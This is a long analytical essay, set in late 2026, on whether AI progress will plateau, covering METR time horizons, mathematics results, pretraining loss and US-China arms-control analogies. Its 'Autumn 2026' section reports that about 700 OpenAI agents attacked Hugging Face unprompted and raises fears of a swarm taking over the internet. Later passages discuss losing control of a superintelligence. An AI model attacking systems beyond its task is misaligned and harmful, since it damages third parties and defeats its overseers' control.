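The index has some weaknesses. Developers can tune their models to do well on particular benchmarks, which makes the models look more capable than they are. Most benchmarks also consist of self-contained problems with definite answers, so a model could climb the index without getting much better at anything else. On the other hand, the index leaves out models that developers keep to themselves. METR's assessment of Anthropic, which found that progress there had roughly doubled in pace, covered three internal models better than any the public has seen, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

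### Time horizons

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI can complete. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives each AI agent six attempts at every task and fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve reaches 50%. The horizon measures how difficult a task the agent can do, and the agent usually works several times faster than a person.

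In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates based on 228 tasks instead of 170:

| Period | Time for the horizon to double | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

These figures depend a good deal on the choice of tasks. With the old set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new set raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, to 214 minutes, and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%. METR also had only 31 tasks that took eight hours or more. It had measured human times for just 5 of them and estimated the rest.

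Models soon became too capable for even the new tasks to measure well. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, but *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR could hardly tell where its upper limit was. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

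On 20 November METR released an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities AI needs for AI research are growing quickly but becoming harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. That is tenfold growth a year, faster than the rate since 2023 but slower than the 89-day figure. So time horizons don't clearly show a further speed-up during 2026, but they show no sign of a plateau.

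Marcus objects that succeeding half the time is a low bar for software that people have to rely on. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and its odds of success halve each time a task doubles in length. It would then succeed 80% of the time on ten-hour tasks, but 99% of the time only on tasks of 24 minutes or less. If the 50% horizon doubles and the odds still fall at the same rate, the 80% and 99% horizons double too. METR has found similar trends at 50% and 80%, but says it would need many more tasks to measure a 99% horizon accurately.

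Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are so artificial, and its sample of human workers so small and biased, that the graph is almost useless for judging whether AI will replace workers. In most of the tasks, a computer scores the result, nobody else is involved, and mistakes do little harm. Witkin is right that this makes a task that takes a person a working week on the graph very different from a week in an office. But flaws that affect every model in the same way don't explain why newer models do so much better than older ones.

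### Mathematics

FrontierMath is a useful check on the other measures because its problems take experts hours or days. The best systems solved under 2% of them in late 2024, about 10% at the start of 2025 and about 25% by October 2025. By September 2026 the best score was 94%, according to the writer Benjamin Todd, who had predicted 32% for the end of that year. The odds of solving a typical problem tripled between January and October 2025, then rose almost fiftyfold in the next 11 months.

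OpenAI commissioned the original FrontierMath problems and has had access to most of them, which could inflate its models' scores. The benchmark also has little room left to show progress. Problems that nobody has solved avoid both difficulties, since no answer exists for a model to memorize.

Progress was especially quick on one famous open problem, the Riemann hypothesis. Proposed in 1859, it states that certain points of a mathematical function, called its nontrivial zeros, all lie on a single line. By 2020 mathematicians had proved this for about 42% of them. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that in August 2026 an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked an unreleased version of Claude to try to prove the hypothesis. The model generated over 600 initial ideas, coordinated about sixty other agents and proved that more than 66% of the zeros lie on the line. Mathematicians condensed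 the argument, and a computer checked every step.

By late November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the whole hypothesis. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196*. Mathematicians helped with both results, so neither result shows what AI can do alone. But models that had stopped improving in 2025 could not have contributed this much.

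These mathematical results are strong evidence that AI's best abilities are still improving. They reveal little about its average performance on other work, because mathematics suits current training methods unusually well and companies choose which successes to announce.

### Pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published pretraining losses for a series of its models, measured on internal code that it had kept out of the training data. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The loss then changed little up to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. In 2026 it fell steeply, to below 0.8, and the model that began solving open mathematical problems had a loss of about 0.76.

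A loss of 0.99 means the model is on average as uncertain as someone choosing between 2.7 equally likely options. A loss of 0.76 corresponds to 2.1 options. The drop from GPT-4 to the 0.76 model is almost twice as large as the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

The flat stretch shows that the reports of late 2024 were largely right. For almost three years, a leading developer made little progress on the measure that scaling laws predict, yet the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 29 points. Developers had found other ways to improve their models, and then pretraining started improving again.

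This series can't show exactly how fast progress is, because nobody knows the lowest loss that any model could reach. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed 37% of the avoidable error if that floor is 0.5, but 71% if it is 0.7. Near the floor, the loss will flatten even if models are still becoming much more capable. Reasoning in steps also greatly improves models' answers without reducing the loss. The figures come from one company, and they aren't directly comparable with other developers' losses, which are measured on different text.

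### How well does AI do real work?

The most serious challenge to these measures comes from companies' records of their own work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared 80% time horizons estimated from benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google published on their internal tasks. For the same models, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

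Naam also estimated an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September by converting ECI scores into time horizons. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. The 26.7 hours may be too high, since the conversion goes well beyond the 16 hours that METR's older tasks could measure reliably. A 50% horizon of one working week would more plausibly go with an 80% horizon of about ten hours, which would still leave a gap of about fiftyfold.

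Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon lengthened much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicted. However, progress at OpenAI looks much faster at lower rates of success. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the share of research tasks that agents completed without help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
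|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than they had on two-to-four-hour tasks in March. If we extrapolate from these four figures, the 50% horizon grew from roughly 50 minutes to a little over two hours, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon, calculated the same way, grew only from about 13 to 17 minutes. This calculation is crude because it extends figures for long tasks to very short ones, but its result for October is close to Naam's 12 minutes. OpenAI's agents apparently got much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones.

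The success of OpenAI's agents depended more on the kind of task than on its length. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looked finished sometimes contained mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct.

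Other tests found that models struggled with judgement. Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own work, with about as much background as a new employee would get. According to Stewart, the best models did well at coding and data analysis but fell short at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. None of the models reliably met Epoch AI's standards. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. The article also reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

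### Why checkable tasks improve faster

Reinforcement learning gives models a great deal of practice at mathematics and programming, but much less at choosing a research direction. It may take months to find out whether such a choice was good, and even then people may disagree.

How fast AI improves at a task seems to depend more on whether a computer can check the result than on how complicated the task is. Slay the Spire is a strategy video game with long chains of decisions, but it ends in a clear win or loss. Stewart reports that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat it to winning over 90% of games at its basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, the best model won only 20%, compared with about 85% for top human players.

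Test tasks also come with everything needed to do them. In a real job, an agent may not know why a colleague made an earlier decision, or may lack permission to open a file. Such problems can occur on tasks of any length. If they make an agent fail 14% of tasks, it has to succeed at 93% of the others to reach 80% overall. If they make it fail more than 20%, it can't reach 80% on even the shortest tasks, however capable it is. This would explain how the 80% horizon at OpenAI could barely move while agents improved quickly at long tasks.

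Part of the gap between the two sets of time horizons comes from the people used for comparison. METR's professionals had never seen the tasks, so they took longer than someone who already knew the project would. If a newcomer needs two hours for a job that a regular employee does in 20 minutes, an AI that succeeds at it is credited with a two-hour task on METR's scale instead of a 20-minute one.

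Models can therefore improve quickly on benchmarks while their reliability improves slowly. This gap matters economically because customers pay for real work. If models kept solving harder mathematical problems but companies still had to check every result, revenue could stop growing, and so could investment.

### Which plateaus can we rule out?

A general technical plateau had not begun by December 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons and the new proofs all support this conclusion, and flaws in a benchmark could not easily explain the proofs. Progress on checkable tasks had not slowed either. On the index, it had been more than twice as fast since late 2024 as before.

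OpenAI's pretraining stalled between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, at least by its own measure. Evidently, one method can stop improving for years without stopping AI progress as a whole, if developers find another in time.

AI companies were still increasing their investment and revenue in 2026, so there was no economic stall. Anthropic's pause in pretraining began too late in the year to affect these measures.

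We can't rule out a slowdown, or even a plateau, in some kinds of work that depend on judgement. Researchers have only recently begun to test such work systematically, so there is no long record. OpenAI's figures show clear improvement between March and October, but they cover only seven months of one company's research. A plateau in reliability on short tasks is also possible and would fit those figures quite well.

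This evidence supports the premise that growing inputs keep producing more capable systems, at least up to 2026. But it doesn't show that progress always needs ever larger training runs, which are the part of AI development that rival states could most easily fund. Many of the gains in 2024 and 2025 came from new training methods, while OpenAI credits much of its improvement in pretraining in 2026 to long-term investment in computing power.

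## Could governments halt the advance by agreement or by conflict?

Politics could end AI progress even if the technology could keep improving and funding continued. Even if no state would stop alone, rivals could agree to stop together, as governments have sometimes done with weapons. Rival governments have also sabotaged each other's projects and gone to war.

### Weapons that rivals agreed to limit

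In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were building bigger battleships, and Japan was spending nearly a third of its national budget on its navy. In February 1922 they signed the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy. They scrapped dozens of ships, agreed to build almost no new battleships for ten years, and limited each ship to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns. A later treaty extended the pause to the end of 1936. Japan refused to renew the limits, and in 1937 it began building the *Yamato*, which had 18-inch guns and displaced over 60,000 tons.

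For about 15 years, rival states stopped the growth of a weapon they all considered vital, the battleship. They managed it without inspectors, because a battleship takes years to build and foreign observers can see it in the shipyard. Smaller violations were easier to hide, and Japan and Italy both understated the size of some cruisers. The navies also put more effort into other ships. The United States turned two unfinished battlecruisers into aircraft carriers, the type of ship that made battleships obsolete in the Second World War.

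Limits on nuclear tests took longer. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union informally paused testing in 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and tested a 50-megaton bomb the next month. In 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the three countries agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Fallout from those tests endangered people in many countries and also made the tests easier to detect. The three countries kept testing underground, partly because they couldn't agree on how many inspections were needed to tell small explosions from earthquakes. France and China refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

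The United States gave up biological weapons on its own in 1969, under President Nixon, before any treaty required it. The weapons work slowly and can infect the side that uses them, and the United States already had nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, which had no system of inspections, and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. The United States suspected cheating by 1980 but did not restart its programme.

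Shared danger helped persuade governments to negotiate, but agreements lasted only where each side could check on the other or had little use for the weapon. Both governments consider AI extremely valuable, so an agreement to halt it would depend on checking. Satellites can spot a large data centre, but they can't show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that the United States speed up work on verification technology for countries that don't trust each other.

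Better methods would also make any limit on computing power less effective over time. If they cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, then after three years a developer who obeys a fixed limit could achieve results that would have required 27 times the limit at the start. To keep capability from rising, governments would have to cut the limit to a third every year.

### Technologies that people left alone

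Restraint can happen without a treaty. AI Impacts, a research group that Katja Grace co-founded, has collected examples of technologies that people didn't pursue despite strong incentives. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Grace gives the example of vaccines against group A strep, a bacterium that kills about half a million people a year. American regulators banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s.

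Her most relevant example is the genetic modification of people. It might make a country more competitive, yet countries have mostly held back without any explicit agreement. After the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

These cases weaken the idea that a technology is inevitable once somebody could gain from it, but they are less helpful for predicting what governments will do about AI. Gene editing would take decades to give a country any advantage, so no government had to worry that a rival would soon use it to win a war. Most of the technologies also met resistance before they had many paying customers, whereas AI already brings in over $100 billion a year.

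### Autumn 2026

The strongest calls to slow AI down came from people building it. On 6 September, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI argued that no company had solved alignment (making AI do what its developers intend) well enough to keep scaling at full speed. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra three days earlier (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*).

Six days later, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to. About 700 agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

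His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic committed to this at once, whatever others did.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, with ways to verify it.

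Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that companies needed to pace frontier AI development, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Elon Musk also supported the call to do so. But Donald Trump called efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). China's foreign ministry accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of fearmongering.

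China had little reason to like the plan. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that Amodei also wanted democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", partly by denying China advanced chips. Japan accepted the 1922 treaty because it guaranteed Japan battleship tonnage equal to 60% of America's. Amodei would have asked China both to slow down and to fall further behind.

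Xi visited Washington from 24 to 26 September. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI, "exactly where it is", and that China agreed. Neither government promised to slow down. The summit's results were a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue about risks and benefits, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), which also quotes Trump's post.

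In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says the channel would work only if each government first made its own companies report serious incidents and the two then agreed on which ones to pass on. VOA also reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the summit's limited results might be close to the most the relationship would allow, and that China is near enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that by mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel.

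A modest communication channel can still come before a real limit. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests less than two months later. But they had already been negotiating over tests for years, whereas the American and Chinese governments had not begun to discuss a limit on AI.

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and have a board committee oversee the whole system. The accord is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it names no common auditor or testing method. None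 of its commitments limits how quickly a company can advance its AI or how capable that AI can become. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027, CNA (2026) reports.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement restricts how armies use AI but not how capable it becomes. The same day, Trump told a meeting of Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, as The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports.

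### A limit on pretraining loss

On 22 November Pachocki made a more specific proposal. Developers would agree on a level of pretraining loss and promise not to go below it until they could better understand and monitor their models. He didn't say what the first limit should be. OpenAI had already reached a loss of about 0.76, and The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that the company expected further transformative abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70.

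Rivals would have to measure their models on the same text, and Microsoft has shown that this is possible. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, supported the proposal and said one of his company's models had scored 0.819 on OpenAI's own test data, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* (2026). Verification is a bigger gap. The proposal doesn't say who would check the results or give an exact milestone for lifting the limit, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

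Even a limit that everyone obeyed might not produce a plateau. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining loss misses at least half of what makes a model capable. Developers at the limit could keep improving their models through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, as OpenAI did between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Pachocki suggests combining the loss with other measurements, which would capture some of what the loss misses but give the companies more to dispute.

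Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" in his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He proposed a law with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. Such a law would slow American companies without capping what they could eventually build.

### Did the premise hold?

The American and Chinese governments both behaved as the premise predicts. The American president refused to slow down, citing China as a reason, even though the heads of leading American companies were asking for a slower pace. His refusal is fairly strong evidence for the premise, because leaders rarely get such an easy opportunity to restrain an industry.

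But no one tested whether the two states would stop together, because neither government offered the other an equal limit with inspections. Trump also had reasons besides China to refuse, including his general dislike of regulation and the economic growth he expected from AI. And three months is a short time, given that the nuclear powers took almost five years to get from their first informal pause to a treaty and went through a nuclear crisis on the way.

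AI companies slowed down a little without waiting for governments. Anthropic postponed a training run, and OpenAI dropped plans to release Astra's successor in September after it did worse on safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). China was probably six to nine months behind, so American companies could pause for weeks without losing their lead, but a halt long enough to count as a plateau would have to include China.

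### Does a race to superintelligence defeat itself?

Some researchers think that fear of a rival, if taken seriously, is a reason to stop racing. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) consider a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at almost everything. States would race for it only if they believed it would let the winner overpower every other military, even nuclear-armed ones. Katzke and Futerman accept this belief for the sake of argument and conclude that, if it is true, racing is far too dangerous.

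If China believed that an American project would soon make its nuclear weapons useless, it would have a strong reason to attack the project before it was finished. China would not have this reason if it didn't understand what was at stake, but then there would be no race. The United States could try to work in secret, but a project that large would be hard to hide. China might also hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody had time for safety. If China could steal the results by spying, the United States would gain little by leading, and if China couldn't, it would have more reason to attack.

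Winning would be dangerous too. An AI that could defeat any army would also threaten the country that built it if its developers lost control. It would have to improve extremely quickly to stay ahead of every rival's AI, which would leave its developers little time to learn how to control it. Even if they kept control, a few people in a company or government would have overwhelming power over their fellow citizens, which could end the democracy the project was meant to protect.

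Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back if it believed the other would too. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Suppose a state thinks there is a probability p that its rival will hold back. It does better by holding back itself when

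10p > 2p + (1 − p),

which means p must be more than 1/9, or about 11%. Very little trust is enough.

The answer depends heavily on those numbers. If leaders think their country could lose its independence by holding back alone, and score that at −100 instead of 0, p has to be above 93% for holding back to make sense. Only very good inspections could make them that confident. If they think they could control a superintelligence and that winning alone would be worth more than 10, they will want to race whatever their rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which trusting the rival doesn't help. So the main disagreement is over how dangerous superintelligence would be to the winner, which nobody can measure in advance.

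States can also enter a race that is bad for them, as they did before the First World War. If the argument's assumptions are right, racing would be unwise, but badly informed or overconfident leaders may race anyway.

The argument applies only to superintelligence that arrives suddenly. If AI improves gradually, rivals can keep up, nobody gains a decisive advantage, and there is less reason for an attack or a ban. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, so governments could ban the first without restricting the second. That was more plausible in 2024 than it is now, because the systems that came closest to automating AI research in 2026 were commercial products or their unreleased successors, built in the same data centres. An agreement that stopped superintelligence might therefore have to stop much ordinary progress too.

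### Deterrence by sabotage

If states can't agree to stop advancing AI, they might force each other to stop. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that any state that makes a bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is the executive whose advertisement told Trump that America must win the AI war.

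A rival would start by spying on the project. It could then ruin training runs with hidden cyberattacks, then openly attack power supplies or cooling systems, and finally bomb the data centres. If both sides know this, neither should try for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat already exists, because data centres are so easy to attack. To keep it stable, they want governments to make clear what would provoke each kind of attack, and to build data centres away from cities.

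The threat works only if the rival notices a bid for dominance in time. Satellite images can show a new data centre but not a better training method, and a large gain might come from running new software on chips already in place. The owner of a finished model can also copy it to many sites, so destroying one building would achieve little.

A nuclear state might doubt that its rival would risk bombing it. A rival willing to take that risk could misjudge what the state is building and start a war.

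Sabotage has also tended to delay projects rather than end them. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2009, and Iran soon replaced them. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger nuclear programme in secret. If each attack on an AI project set it back six months and attacks came every two years, the project would still make 18 months of progress in every 24. Attacks alone would produce a plateau only if they undid progress as fast as developers made it. The threat of attack could have more effect than the attacks themselves, by persuading both sides to keep their AI just below the level that would provoke one.

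### A war over Taiwan

A war over Taiwan could stop the growth of computing power even if no one were targeting AI. An invasion would probably not give China working control of TSMC's factories, which make nearly all leading American AI chips. The factories depend on foreign parts and engineers, and Bloomberg reported in 2024 that TSMC and ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, could disable those machines remotely. Bloomberg's economists estimated that year that a war would cost about $10 trillion, or 10% of world output, so investors would have less money for AI just as chips ran short.

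Better methods could keep progress going for a while without new chips. If they still had the same effect as tripling compute each year, the reducible error in pretraining would fall by about 5% a year under the pessimistic exponent of −0.05, compared with 13% when compute also grows fivefold. If methods improved only 1.5-fold a year because researchers couldn't run larger experiments, the error would fall by 2% a year. That would be a severe slowdown, which most users might not be able to tell from a plateau.

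Wars have also sped up technology, as the Second World War did with radar, jet engines, computers and the atomic bomb. A government at war could take chips from chatbots and video generators and give them to researchers, which might speed up the most advanced projects for a year or two. But in the 1940s the United States could build new factories at home with machines it already knew how to make, whereas today it could not replace Taiwan's chip factories nearly as quickly. A nuclear war could also destroy data centres and electricity grids.

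## What evidence would tell a plateau from continued progress?

A severe slowdown, a deliberate halt and a technical plateau can look the same for a year or more. It is just as easy to mistake an approaching plateau for continued progress, because AI heading for a plateau improves almost exactly like AI that isn't until it gets fairly close to its ceiling.

### Why a bend shows up late

People who expect a plateau usually draw a logistic curve, the standard S-curve. It starts by growing at a constant percentage rate, then slows and levels off at a ceiling, K:

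L(t) = K/(1 + e<sup>−r(t − m)</sup>)

Here r is the early growth rate and m is the turning point, when the curve reaches half its ceiling and its gains start to shrink. Long before m, the curve is almost identical to the exponential E(t) = K·e<sup>r(t − m)</sup>. Dividing L by E gives

L/E = 1 − L/K.

The logistic curve is therefore below the matching exponential by a percentage equal to the share of its ceiling it has reached. At 10% of its ceiling, it is 10% below the exponential.

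Suppose AI's time horizon doubles every four months at first but has a ceiling of 100 hours:

| Month | Exponential (hours) | Logistic (hours) | Share of ceiling reached, and shortfall | Exponential divided by logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3% | 1.03 |
| 8 | 12.5 | 11.1 | 11% | 1.13 |
| 12 | 25 | 20 | 20% | 1.25 |
| 16 | 50 | 33 | 33% | 1.5 |
| 20 | 100 | 50 | 50% | 2 |
| 24 | 200 | 67 | 67% | 3 |
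| 28 | 400 | 80 | 80% | 5 |

If measurements can be wrong by a factor of 1.5, nobody can tell the two curves apart until month 16, when AI has reached a third of its ceiling. Eight months later it has reached two thirds. In practice the bend is even harder to see, because forecasters must estimate the exponential from the same data, and a slightly slower exponential fits the start of the bend quite well.

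METR gives a similar reason for not fitting logistic curves to its time horizons. With data from only the early part of the curve, small differences can produce "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings. In the example, the horizon at month 8 is 11.1 hours if the ceiling is 100 hours and 12.3 hours if it is 1,000. Measurements would have to be accurate to within about 10% to distinguish the two.

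Some measurement errors would not hide a slowdown. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined the uncertainty in how long people take to do METR's tasks. An error as large as the usual difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor doesn't bend the curve. Errors that grow with task length are more worrying. If METR's harder tasks went to more skilled people, who finished them faster, METR would underestimate the length of those tasks and steady progress would look like a slowdown. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

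Whether a turning point appears also depends on the scale used to measure progress. Time horizons have curved steeply upwards, while the same models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) have risen roughly in a straight line. A bend might therefore appear on only one scale, though a true plateau would be flat on both.

Equal steps in task length aren't always equally hard, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Lee gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 40 minutes for o1, so some of the apparent progress between them may have come from this easy stretch. That can't explain the rapid growth since then.

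### A curve that flattened too early

Ge, Bastani and Bastani made the best-known attempt to find a slowdown in METR's data in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026). They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of the 15 models that had each been the best of their time, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. They concluded that a plateau was at least plausible.

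Ge and colleagues' logistic curve fitted the data much better than METR's exponential, with a typical error of about 5 minutes instead of 18. But the comparison isn't fair, as they acknowledge. They chose their curve to minimize the errors in minutes, so the few recent models with long horizons almost entirely determined the fit. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, which gives a 20% error the same weight for a one-minute horizon as for a two-hour one. The logistic curve also has an extra adjustable number, and a more flexible curve can usually get closer to the data it is fitted to.

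The ceiling implied by the curve must have been below about four and a half hours, because the curve reached half its ceiling in June 2025 and GPT-5, released two months later, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. METR then changed its tasks, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. On the new scale, the ceiling would be about seven hours.

The curve failed within months. Claude Opus 4.6's estimate of about 12 hours was already above what it predicted in February 2026, though the estimate's margin of error was wide. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR then put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the most it could measure without new tasks. By November, GPT-6 Astra could reportedly complete tasks that take about a working week.

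Ge and colleagues also proposed a more interesting model with two parts. One is a model's base ability, which comes mostly from pretraining, and the other is its ability to reason in steps. Each follows its own logistic curve, and they multiply:

horizon = c × base × (1 + d × reasoning),

where c and d are fitted constants. If one part starts to grow quickly just as the other levels off, the product can look exponential for years. They put the turning point for base ability in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. Unless developers found another breakthrough as large as reasoning, progress would then level off.

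This version predicted about the same horizons as METR's exponential until early July 2026, so continued improvement in models released in the spring isn't enough to refute it. But those models improved faster than either curve predicted. METR's original trend, doubling every seven months from GPT-5, gives a horizon of about 7 hours by July, or 10 on the newer tasks. Claude Mythos Preview had already passed that, and horizons kept growing quickly in the autumn, when the two-part curve should have been flattening.

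The long flat stretch in OpenAI's pretraining loss fits the two-part model's account of the past, in which base ability had levelled off and reasoning had taken over. But a logistic curve with a fixed ceiling can't start rising again after it has flattened, so the model can't account for the recovery in 2026. The idea that exponential progress needs a series of new advances has held up much better than the model's dates.

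The team presented the paper at the ICML machine learning conference under a more confident title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. The abstract still says that the paper aims to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* is a direct reply to the analysis. It shows that the next model released after the analysis missed the fitted curve, and compares the mistake with official forecasts that predicted year after year that solar power's growth would level off. It accepts that all exponential growth must end, but argues that anyone who predicts when needs to explain the process behind it.

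Astral Codex Ten recommends that people who can't explain the process behind a trend use Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long again as it already has. In one version, a trend that has lasted t years has an s/(t + s) chance of ending within the next s years. Seven years of rapid progress since 2019 would give a 2/9 chance, or 22%, that it ends within two years. But the answer depends on when the trend began. If we count from the first reasoning models, 20 months before the article, the chance is 55%. The rule is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing else, but we know a fair amount about chips, data and money.

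### What would a fair test look like?

Forecasters should commit to their curves before the results arrive, and judge them only on models they did not use in the fit. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* made such a forecast. It predicted that time horizons would stop growing tenfold a year in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing power and became more expensive to expand. In November 2026 horizons were still growing about tenfold a year. The forecast also covers 2027, and if growth slows then, both the timing and the reason it gave will have been roughly right.

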